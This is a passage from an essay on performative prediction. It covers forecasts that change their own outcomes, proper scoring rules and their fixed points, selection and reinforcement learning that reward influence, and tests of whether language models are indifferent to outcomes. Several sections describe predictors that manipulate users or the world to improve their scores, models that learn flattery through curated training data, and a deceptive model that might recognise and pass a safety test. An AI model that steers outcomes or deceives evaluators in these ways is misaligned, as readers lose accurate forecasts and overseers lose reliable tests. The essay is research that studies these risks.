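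Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) collects less dramatic cases. In the summer of 2014, forecasters warned that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. Their forecast was widely reported, and it was far too high, partly because it helped trigger the international response that contained the epidemic. It assumed no further intervention, so its failure doesn't show that the forecasters misunderstood the disease.

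### Stable and optimal predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. There are then two ways for a model to be the best one. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about:

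$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data that it has in fact brought about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The first definition compares worlds as well as predictions. The second holds fixed the world that results from the stable model's predictions, and requires that no other model predict that world better. On a fixed corpus, $D$ is the same for every $\theta$, so the two definitions agree and both reduce to ordinary learning.

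If the prediction is a probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper (the honest report has a better expected score than any other), a stable prediction is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it.

### A forecast of a petrol shortage

A newspaper publishes the probability $p$ that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend, and drivers react by filling their tanks. The stations then run dry with probability

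$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p .$$

The only fixed point is 0.5, the solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$. A forecast of 50 per cent produces shortages on half of weekends, and any other forecast turns out wrong.

The newspaper scores its forecaster with the Brier penalty, the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome (1 for a shortage, 0 otherwise). The expected penalty is $0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of a shortage | Expected Brier penalty |
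|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, gets the worst score. A forecaster that optimises its score by influencing the outcome will announce that a shortage is either impossible or certain, and will be wrong by 20 percentage points in either case. The expected penalty is the sum of the squared inaccuracy, $(p-f)^2$, and the unpredictability of the event, $f(1-f)$. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0 adds 0.04 to the first term but removes 0.09 from the second.

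Retraining on observed frequencies gives a different result. If the newspaper starts by announcing 0, it sees shortages on 20 per cent of weekends and changes its forecast to 0.2. Shortages then rise to 32 per cent, so it announces 0.32, then 0.392, and continues towards 0.5, with the remaining gap shrinking by 40 per cent each time. Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimization*. The expected penalty rises at every step, from 0.20 towards 0.25, because each update only matches the forecast to the last observed frequency and never compares the penalty at 0.5 with the penalty at 0.

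Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is suitably curved and the data do not react too strongly to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of their conditions is missing. For example, suppose the town sends extra tankers whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, which cuts the probability of a shortage from 0.8 to 0.1. A forecast of 0.8 brings the tankers, so the probability becomes 0.1, but a forecast of 0.1 keeps them away, so it returns to 0.8. Retraining alternates between the two forever, and no forecast the newspaper could print would be accurate. Such sudden changes are common in practice, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

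### Two gradients

The difference between the two kinds of forecaster comes down to one term in a derivative. Write the expected penalty as $L(p,q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, where $q$ is the probability of a shortage. Since $q = f(p)$, the full derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dp}L(p, f(p)) = \underbrace{2\,(p - f(p))}_{\text{outcome taken as given}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,(1-2p)}_{\text{effect through the world}} .$$

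The second term corresponds to the text term that disappears when the corpus is fixed. In the petrol example, the first term is $0.8(p-0.5)$ and the sum of both terms is $-0.4(p-0.5)$, which has the opposite sign. At a forecast of 0.3, gradient descent using only the first term, $-0.16$, raises the forecast towards 0.5, whereas using the full gradient, $+0.08$, lowers it towards 0.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for any number of outcomes. With suitably curved scoring rules, the first gradient vanishes at fixed points and nowhere else. The paper also describes the problem as a game in which the forecaster chooses $p$ to match the world and the world responds with $f(p)$. If both move at once, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates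 the response, it chooses the performatively optimal report.

Which gradient a system follows depends on the training method. Some software records the outcome as a 1 or a 0, then differentiates the penalty on that record. This method follows the first gradient on average, even though the forecast influenced the outcome. *Policy gradients*, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that make high-scoring outputs more likely, follow the full gradient, because an output's score includes any benefit from its effect on the outcome. Choosing among several trained forecasters by their scores also favours those that improve their scores by influencing the outcome. So two developers could use the same scoring rule on the same town and get one forecaster that tends towards 0.5 and another that tends towards 0 or 1.

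### How inaccurate can a well-scored forecast be?

Proper scoring rules were designed for forecasters who cannot influence the event they predict. McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Oesterheld and colleagues asked how much goes wrong without it, when an expert (a person or an AI) knows how the world will respond to its report and chooses the report that maximises its expected score.

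They first prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor a report that is not a fixed point. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that is the only fixed point but some other report scores better. This holds even if any change in the report must move the true probability by a smaller amount.

These cases are also typical. If the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report strictly between the extremes is a fixed point is zero. This follows from the derivative above. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second term is zero too. With two outcomes and the Brier penalty, that requires either no influence at that point or a fixed point at exactly 0.5. The petrol example has its fixed point at 0.5, but the penalty is at its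 maximum there. With weaker influence and a fixed point elsewhere, the distortion is less obvious. If shortages occur with probability $0.24 + 0.4p$, the fixed point is 0.4, but the best-scoring report is 0.2, after which the true probability is 0.32. Someone who saw that forecaster's record might just think it was a bit overconfident.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error. With two outcomes and the Brier penalty, the reported probability can differ from the true one by at most half the slope of $f$. If each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the event's probability by half a point, the best-scoring report could be wrong by up to 25 points. In their simulations, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5.

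Language models train on the logarithmic rule, which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. This rule discourages extreme reports because it gives an infinite penalty if an event that was called impossible happens. The corresponding limit is a little under half as large, but the problem remains. In the original petrol example, the best reports under this rule are about 17 and 83 per cent, and shortages then occur about 30 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively.

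Oesterheld and colleagues construct a scoring rule for events with two outcomes that can make the optimal report as accurate as one likes. But the rule uses exponential functions, so the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously with the probability. With a slope of 0.6 and a permitted error of 0.01 (in their measure of distance), a small mistake near a probability of two thirds would have to be penalized about 1,200 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. A network trained this way might hardly learn to predict events with a probability near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect.

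With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When the forecaster's influence is small, the best possible bound on the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-outcome result gives little reason to expect its errors to be small.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. Across 948 completed runs, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true distribution averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. These are toy worlds, and nobody knows how strongly readers of AI forecasts respond, so the figures are better evidence of how easily errors arise than of how large they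 would be in practice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reached the same basic conclusion with a separate model of two-outcome forecasts, in which strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the world.

These errors all come from a predictor that considers how its report changes its score, so it is outcome-sensitive by definition. An indifferent predictor that understands its influence has no reason to leave a fixed point. Its forecasts would be accurate and readers could rely on them when making decisions, but the forecasts could still do harm.

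### When several answers would come true

A bank run can have more than one fixed point, because depositors who expect a run will cause one. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$ of a run, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are accurate, but depositors would have a strong preference.

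Under retraining, the forecaster's starting point determines which fixed point it reaches. At 0.6 the slope of $f$ is greater than 1, so small deviations grow. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 will drift down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 will drift up to 0.9. The initial difference might come from a few extra articles about failing banks in the training data. The forecaster at 0.9 gives that number because runs followed its past forecasts nine times out of ten, not because it is trying to cause them.

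A forecaster that optimises its score prefers some of them to others. Accurate reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, while the middle one has a penalty of 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that such a forecaster never prefers a fixed point that lies between others. But if it can also give inaccurate reports, its best option in this example is to announce that a run is certain. A run then follows about 95 per cent of the time, for an expected penalty of 0.054. The lowest penalty it can get by forecasting calm is about 0.078, because calm is slightly less predictable than a run.

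Elections can work the same way. Sempere quotes a paper on opinion polls that proves there is always at least one forecast that will come true once published and leave the winner unchanged. There may also be forecasts that come true only because publishing them changes the winner, and a pollster who published one would look perfectly accurate afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues consider whether people would filter out the bad cases by refusing to act on forecasts of catastrophe, but they are not reassured. If only attractive forecasts can come true, a model that selects among fixed points will favor futures that seem good to its readers, which may not be good futures. People also sometimes bring about an outcome they all dislike, because acting on the forecast is rational for each person individually. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run should withdraw her money, even if she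 knows the run would stop if everybody ignored the forecast. This second problem also arises with an indifferent predictor.

A self-fulfilling medical forecast could do harm that would be hard to notice. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes Chris, a coma patient whose brain tests suggest a poor outcome. His doctors therefore withdraw life support and he dies, so the prognosis comes true whether or not he could have recovered. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients like Chris would die even with continued treatment, and that doctors withdraw treatment whenever the forecast risk of death is at least 90 per cent. There are then two fixed points: 0.6, where treatment continues, and 1, where doctors withdraw it. If a hospital has always withdrawn treatment after such tests, its records show that every patient died. A model trained on those records will forecast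 a 100 per cent risk, doctors will continue to withdraw treatment, and the resulting deaths will match the forecast.

The records in this example are a fixed corpus, so training gave the model no reward for influence, and the model can be completely indifferent to whether Chris lives. Collecting more data of the same kind won't expose the problem. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor is stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. To discover the other fixed point, the hospital would have to keep treating some patients despite the forecast. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that performative systems give developers, deployers and regulators new responsibilities. That seems right, and indifference adds to their responsibility because an indifferent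 predictor will not favor the better fixed point.

A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* pointed out that a correct forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the sun would have risen anyway. The reply conceded that the term should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points, and that a single fixed point is probably safer than several.

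Several fixed points also make indifference harder to test. In the pyrite and hematite case, an operator could disconnect the answer from its effects and see whether the answer changed. Here even an indifferent forecaster should change its answer when nobody will read it, because the event then has a different probability. A deviation from the true frequency would be evidence of steering if the forecaster knew how people would respond. But a forecaster that accurately reports 0.9 may have drifted there from 0.65 or may have picked it for its score, and researchers can't tell which from one forecast. They would need many forecasts to see whether predictable outcomes occur more often than the starting points can explain.

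### What would a model trained on fixed text answer?

In pretraining, the network's forecasts never changed the documents it was predicting. The loss therefore didn't depend on whether the network would ignore its own influence, look for a forecast that stays accurate once published (a fixed point), or choose a forecast that makes the world easier to predict. Two models could predict old newspapers equally well and still differ in which of these they do when someone publishes their answers.

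If stations in the petrol example run dry on 30 per cent of weekends in towns without a published forecast, a model that answers as if nobody will read its forecast outputs 0.3. Once that forecast is published, shortages occur on 38 per cent of weekends. Everitt and colleagues would expect the model to answer 0.3.

A model with a good understanding of the world might do better. Its corpus contains histories of panic buying and bank runs, so it may be able to predict how drivers react to newspaper forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an AI trained on historical data that chooses its prediction to match its beliefs, without considering what the prediction will cause. If its beliefs about the event still respond correctly to the prediction, the prediction can match them only at a fixed point, which is 0.5 in this case. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer than an AI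 that optimises its predictions through their effects on the world, because the reports are honest and the fixed point isn't selected to serve a goal.

It is less clear how a language model would reach a forecast that satisfies $p = f(p)$. John_Maxwell doubted that a predictor could take its own unfinished answer into account, but a model that reasons in writing can draft a forecast, estimate how readers will react and revise the draft, or it can solve the equation directly. A model can also approach such a forecast without reasoning about itself. If the newspaper asks for a new forecast every week and the prompt includes last week's, a model that correctly predicts how drivers respond to last week's forecast will answer 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, the same sequence as in retraining but with no change to its parameters.

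A base model would give 0 or 1 because of the score only if it preferred to be easily proved right, and pretraining never rewarded that preference. The preference would have to come from a goal the model acquired by accident or, more likely, from a character it is imitating. A campaign manager predicts victory partly to raise turnout, and a base model that continues the campaign's press release should predict victory too.

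A model that aims for a fixed point can still miss it, because past records often don't show how people respond to forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if an earlier forecaster always gave the same answer in the same circumstances, its records cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the circumstances. Suppose the newspaper had announced 0.3 every week and shortages followed 38 per cent of the time. That record fits the true response, $0.2 + 0.6p$, but it also fits a constant 0.38, where drivers ignore the newspaper, and $0.5 - 0.4p$, where the forecast prompts the stations to order more petrol. The fixed points of these three responses are 0.5, 0.38 and about 0.36, so a model could solve for the fixed point perfectly and still print the wrong number.

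Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a forecast's effect on the outcome can be recovered under certain conditions, for example if past forecasts were recorded and contained some randomness. Web text contains many conflicting forecasts of the same events, but forecasters usually disagree because they know different things. A warning in an old newspaper is therefore evidence of trouble as well as a possible cause of it. A model's own warning can only be a cause, but the model may treat it as evidence, as the restaurant AI does with its cheeseburgers.

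## What changes when outputs feed back into training or selection?

The argument from the fixed corpus fails if a model's outputs can change its training text or affect whether developers keep the model, and both already happen. Some of this feedback only changes what a model learns to predict. Other feedback favours a model because of what its outputs caused, which rewards influence even when every gradient update is an ordinary prediction update.

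| Feedback | What it changes | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Later corpora include text by older models | The text the next model predicts | No, unless people select the text for its effects |
| A model keeps training on data from its own use | The text the same model predicts next | No, if the updates are ordinary and nobody selects the data |
| Developers choose among checkpoints by their results in use | Which parameters developers keep | Yes |
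| Models compete for users | Which models and training methods spread | Yes |

### Text by older models

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) write that future corpora will probably contain more model-written text, because developers are using up the existing public text while models keep adding to it. Some developers clean their data or watermark their models' outputs, and others ignore the problem.

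When a new model trains on web text that an older model wrote, that text is still fixed during the training run, so the new model just learns to predict a mixture of human and machine writing. The older model would gain nothing in training by filling the web with easily predicted text, because the new model's loss doesn't update the older model's parameters.

Most research on this feedback is about *model collapse*, in which models trained on model-written text lose variety and their output eventually stops resembling the original data. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. Somebody rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results. There is a 16 per cent chance that no 2 comes up, in which case the reweighted die will never produce one. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the same pattern in models, which lose rare cases first and most of their variety later.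 It also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

Collapse is easy to mistake for steering because both make the text easier to predict. The two-token corpus, where 40 per cent of documents start with B and are much easier to continue, offers a way to distinguish them. Suppose each generation of models learns the frequencies in a finite sample of the previous generation's documents. The share of B rises and falls by chance until every document starts with the same token. That token will be B in 40 per cent of such experiments if the models only reproduce the frequencies in their samples, and more often if they steer towards easy text. Real networks would complicate the test, since they may learn easy text more accurately and sampling software often favours likely tokens.

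*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeatedly training language models on model outputs strengthened, weakened or reversed the political lean of the text, depending on the lean of the human data. Losses of quality and diversity also varied between datasets. These results look more like data-dependent drift than a general tendency to steer, although the experiments weren't designed to detect steering.

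### Text that people have selected

People choose which model outputs to post. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. A public dataset of its pictures contains only those that users chose to enlarge. A model trained on this dataset learns what users picked rather than what the generator typically produced.

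In their analysis, a user sees several outputs and is more likely to pick those with a higher reward $r(x)$, which stands for how much the user likes output $x$. The next model then learns to predict the picked outputs by ordinary maximum likelihood. If the user chooses from a very large number of candidates, the probability of each output changes in proportion to $e^{r(x)}$, so after $t$ generations

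$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)} .$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have this distribution as its target if the penalty for leaving the original model shrank as $1/t$. Selection has the effect of a reward, even though no update in any of the runs contains a reward.

Selection can shift a model's outputs even when users choose between only two drafts. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's drafts are flattering, and users who see one flattering draft and one plain one pick the flattering one two times in three. Then 13 per cent of the chosen drafts are flattering. If each new model trains only on the drafts that users chose from the previous one, the share reaches about 73 per cent after ten generations. Without selection, it would stay at 10 per cent on average.

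Each of these models could still be an indifferent predictor. The last one flatters because it learned from flattering text, and it would do so even if nobody were going to read its output. But the sequence of models has been under pressure to affect readers, and a reader who wants to avoid manipulation has little reason to care which model that pressure acted on.

Readers' tastes can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that after each generation users' preferences move partway towards what the new model typically produces. If developers train only on selected outputs, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and users come to prefer it. Mixing in enough fixed reference data prevents this and leads to the same final state from any starting point.

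Their proof guarantees this only for very small amounts of selected text. If users pick the best possible output over the worst by about seven to one, the constants in the proof require selected model text to be under 1 per cent of the mixture. The result may well hold for larger shares. Their model also assumes that every output changes tastes in the same way. If some outputs were unusually good at making people want more of them, the same process would presumably favour those outputs.

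Selection across generations can build up a tendency only if text carries it from one model to the next. Text may carry more than readers notice. In *subliminal learning*, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Even if the effect is general, the transfer of a favourite animal is weak evidence that a goal of influencing readers would transfer too.

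### Training on a model's own deployment data

If a company keeps training a deployed model on conversations or outcomes from its use, the training data depend on the parameters that the company is updating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank that retrains its lending model on past loans. The bank sees repayment records only for applicants the model approved, so the model could go on underestimating how likely rejected applicants are to repay indefinitely.

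When a model's outputs feed back into its training, the model adapts to data it helped create. But as with the petrol forecaster, ordinary prediction updates give it no credit for making that data easier to predict.

In a small example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), training a model on labels describing its own behaviour changed that behaviour. When the researchers collected new answers to some of the training prompts, only 70 per cent of the behaviour labels still applied. The median answer length had also fallen from 178 to 140 words.

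The model does not seem to have made itself easier to predict, at least judging by a related oversight task. In that task, the old labels failed for 48 per cent of very short answers, compared with 16 per cent of answers of normal length.

The company would start to reward influence if it trained only on conversations that ended with a purchase or a satisfied user, or if its updates credited each output with what happened afterwards, as reinforcement learning does.

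### Choosing models by their results

Selecting whole models by their results rewards influence, because the models are compared after their outputs have had their effects. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, this care reduces the risk from 90 to 20 per cent.

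A forecaster trained by gradient descent on the recorded outcomes never converges, for the same reason as in the example of the town that sends extra petrol tankers.

The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough that the patient gets no extra care. Its Brier penalty is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast slightly above the threshold. A hospital that tried many forecasters and kept the one with the best record would therefore tend to keep one whose forecasts maximise deaths, even if no one had trained it to do that.

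Developers do something similar when they choose among checkpoints by how well each does with users. Picking the best of ten provides at most 3.3 bits of information ($\log_2 10$), which is enough to favour a tendency that one of them happens to have but not enough to build an elaborate strategy. The danger grows if the developer repeatedly trains new candidates from the winner and selects again.

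Competition between companies also selects among models repeatedly, and it may not select for accuracy. A model can keep its users by giving good answers or by making them dependent on it, and both look the same in the sales figures. Such competition rewards influence over people. But it is slower than gradient descent, and much of its effect comes through companies copying each other's methods.

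Selection is one of four ways in which, according to Hudson, a predictor could come to optimise outcomes even if nobody deliberately trains it through its effects on the world:

1. The model searches among possible predictions and chooses by expected score, either because developers designed it that way or because it learned to.
2. Selection pressures other than gradient descent act on the models, such as economic competition or *population-based training*, which copies the better performers in a group of learners.
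3. The model learns only from historical data, then generalises to an environment where it can influence the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Search and generalisation could be a problem even for a model trained on a fixed corpus, since neither requires feedback from its outputs.

Hudson also ran experiments in which the gradient did pass through a prediction's effects. A small network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user tended to choose the action with the most attractive forecast. The network learned to steer the user toward results that were easier to predict. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. When Hudson cut the gradient through the user's decision, a network that had already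 learned to manipulate the user did so less, but a method designed to remove the manipulation reduced it faster and further. Returning to historical data may therefore not fully undo what a model has learned from earlier feedback.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the main experiments on whether a training method leads a learner to act on such incentives. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if doing so would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. The experiments tested whether changing the training method, but not the loss or reward, could reveal a hidden incentive.

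In their main test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | ½ |
| Defect | −1 | −½ |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by half a point but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. But the learner is supposed to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperating is a failure here, though it usually counts as good behaviour in this game, because the learner is giving up current reward to improve its own future situation.

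In a companion test with supervised learning, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be zero in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. This is similar to putting extra probability on B to get an easier second token.

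Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many failed. This method replaced the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent at regular intervals. Failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

One explanation is that this outer process can evaluate a learner over a longer period than the learner's own updates do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that adjusted the parameters to increase total reward over several rounds. This algorithm also produced cooperation, but not when it used the reward from only one round.

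Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every round. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and one switches to defection. It gets a reward of ½ that round, so the software replaces one of the others with a copy of it. Two rounds later, both defectors are getting −½ while the cooperators still get 0, and the software begins to replace the defectors. Each comparison uses only the current round's rewards, but a learner's current reward depends partly on its last move, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated then.

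A form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward for each action, sometimes failed even without an outer process. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But a learner tends to repeat its last move, so its data are mostly cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −½. Cooperating can therefore look as good as defecting. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, since in both cases a system treats what tends to accompany its action as an effect of that action.

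*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses this result to show how counterintuitive the incentives in training can be. The result was also fragile. The learner learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the failures by *context swapping*, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits another. The method was less reliable with small populations and very short intervals, where up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative.

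They then simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles, and trained a small network to predict clicks. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra shift appeared only in networks that were more than 60 per cent accurate, perhaps because weaker ones couldn't pick up the incentive. Context swapping didn't help here.

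These are toy experiments from 2020. The prisoner's dilemma learner has a single adjustable parameter, and the news service experiment is set up so that the service changes its users. The experiments show that adding selection can make a training method reward influence without any change to the loss, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in language model development. Later work has mostly studied related questions, such as where repeated training leads, which Wei and colleagues study, or what happens when researchers deliberately pass the gradient through the effects.

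### Testing a language model for indifference

Krueger has suggested running the prisoner's dilemma test on pretrained language models to detect any that have become sensitive to outcomes. But the test was meant for learning algorithms, which get their goal from the rewards, so a model that has already been trained has to get the goal in some other way.

Researchers could describe the game in a prompt, but the model's answer might depend heavily on the wording, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Krueger thinks it would be more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that rewards only the current round. If the model still learned to cooperate, he would treat that as fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous and wouldn't deploy it without further investigation. A pass would be less informative, because a deceptive model might recognise the test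 from the paper that describes it, which is probably in the training data.

An indifferent model could also fail the test by imitating people. People often cooperate in repeated games, so a model that predicts a human player may cooperate without any interest in the next round. Participants in the discussion of Krueger's proposal suggested looking for the same behaviour across a wide range of prompts, or setting the test in an invented language so that the model has little to imitate. Researchers could also remove the later benefit of cooperation and see whether the model still cooperates. If it does, it is probably playing a cooperative character. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because a simulated character can understand the rewards too.

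Nobody appears to have published results from Krueger's test on a pretrained language model. In the closest experiment, from 2022, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment asked models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one toxic and one helpful. Across 1,088 prompts, four base GPT-3 models showed almost no average preference between the two letters. Three of the four corresponding InstructGPT models, which had further training, clearly favoured the letter of the helpful answer. Most of the InstructGPT models had trained on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave top marks, so they are an early example of training on selected text.

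The letters are harmless, so Murphy and Kinniment first thought the models must be avoiding the toxic words that would come next. They later realised that a model might avoid the letter A because it appeared next to toxic text in the prompt. The base models' results are consistent with indifference, as were those in the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. However, the options here differed in toxicity, and a base model has no obvious reason to avoid toxic text.

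Murphy and Kinniment also proposed a test of whether a base model steers towards predictable text, which it might plausibly favour. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, and one occurrence is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". The string is extremely easy to predict once it has started. An indifferent predictor should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this", while a model that steers towards predictable text should give it a higher probability.

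This avoids both problems with the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers don't have to tell the model its goal, and imitation predicts a definite number that they can count in the corpus. But the test uses the kind of text where training would have corrected a distortion. Steering is more likely to survive in long passages that the model wrote itself, where nobody knows the right probability.

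## Does reinforcement fine-tuning make a model sensitive to outcomes?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text the model generates, and makes outputs more likely if a high reward followed them. The model can therefore earn more reward by choosing a token for its effect on what comes later, which it could never do in pretraining on a fixed corpus. There is good evidence that some models trained with reinforcement learning adjust their behaviour to suit whatever they predict will score them. It is less clear whether they also choose outputs for their effects on the wider world.

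### The text term comes back

Write $D$ for the corpus, $p_\theta$ for the network's probabilities and $r(y)$ for the reward that a transcript $y$ earns. Pretraining and reinforcement learning then follow these two gradients uphill:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[r(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

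Pretraining averages over text that people collected, with every document weighted equally, while reinforcement learning averages over the network's own samples and weights each by its reward. The reinforcement learning gradient has the same form as the text term that vanishes on a fixed corpus, with the reward in place of the loss. Because the reward $r(y)$ depends on the whole transcript and multiplies the term for every token, the update to an early token's probability also depends on what comes later.

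In the two-token corpus, x always follows B but follows A only a quarter of the time. Suppose software samples the first token from the network, a person adds the second with the same frequencies, and the reward is 1 if the transcript ends in x. The reward is then always 1 after B and averages 0.25 after A.

If the network gives B a probability of $b$, its expected reward is $b + 0.25(1-b)$. This increases linearly with $b$, so it is highest at $b = 1$. When a pretrained network gives B its true frequency of 0.4, the expected gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, but reinforcement learning pushes the network towards B from the first update.

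*Where RL Breaks* (2026) uses a common version of the method, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response gets its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation, and that number is applied to every token in the response. Suppose that three of eight transcripts start with B and all three end in x, while the other five start with A and only one of them ends in x. The average reward is 0.5, so the four transcripts ending in x get +1 and the other four get −1. For the first token, these numbers add up to +3 for B and −3 for A.

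If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, none of them gets any credit. *Where RL Breaks* also points out that a model learns how to act in a situation only from the continuations it samples there. Reinforcement learning can't reward a clever way of influencing people until the model tries it. But a model pretrained on many sales letters will probably try some of these methods quite early.

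Developers usually limit how far the model can move. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)/c\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and a larger $c$ makes the reward count for less. With $c = 1$, the best probability for B in the example is 0.59, and with $c = 0.25$ it is 0.93. The penalty weakens the incentive to choose B but does not remove it.

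The result changes if the network writes both tokens. It can then learn to always put x after A, which removes B's advantage. With a very weak penalty, the best policy always ends in x and starts with B 73 per cent of the time, which is also how often corpus documents that end in x start with B. An indifferent predictor would write the same transcripts if it were conditioned on the document ending in x. So even when reinforcement learning rewards an outcome, it can produce behaviour that prediction could also produce.

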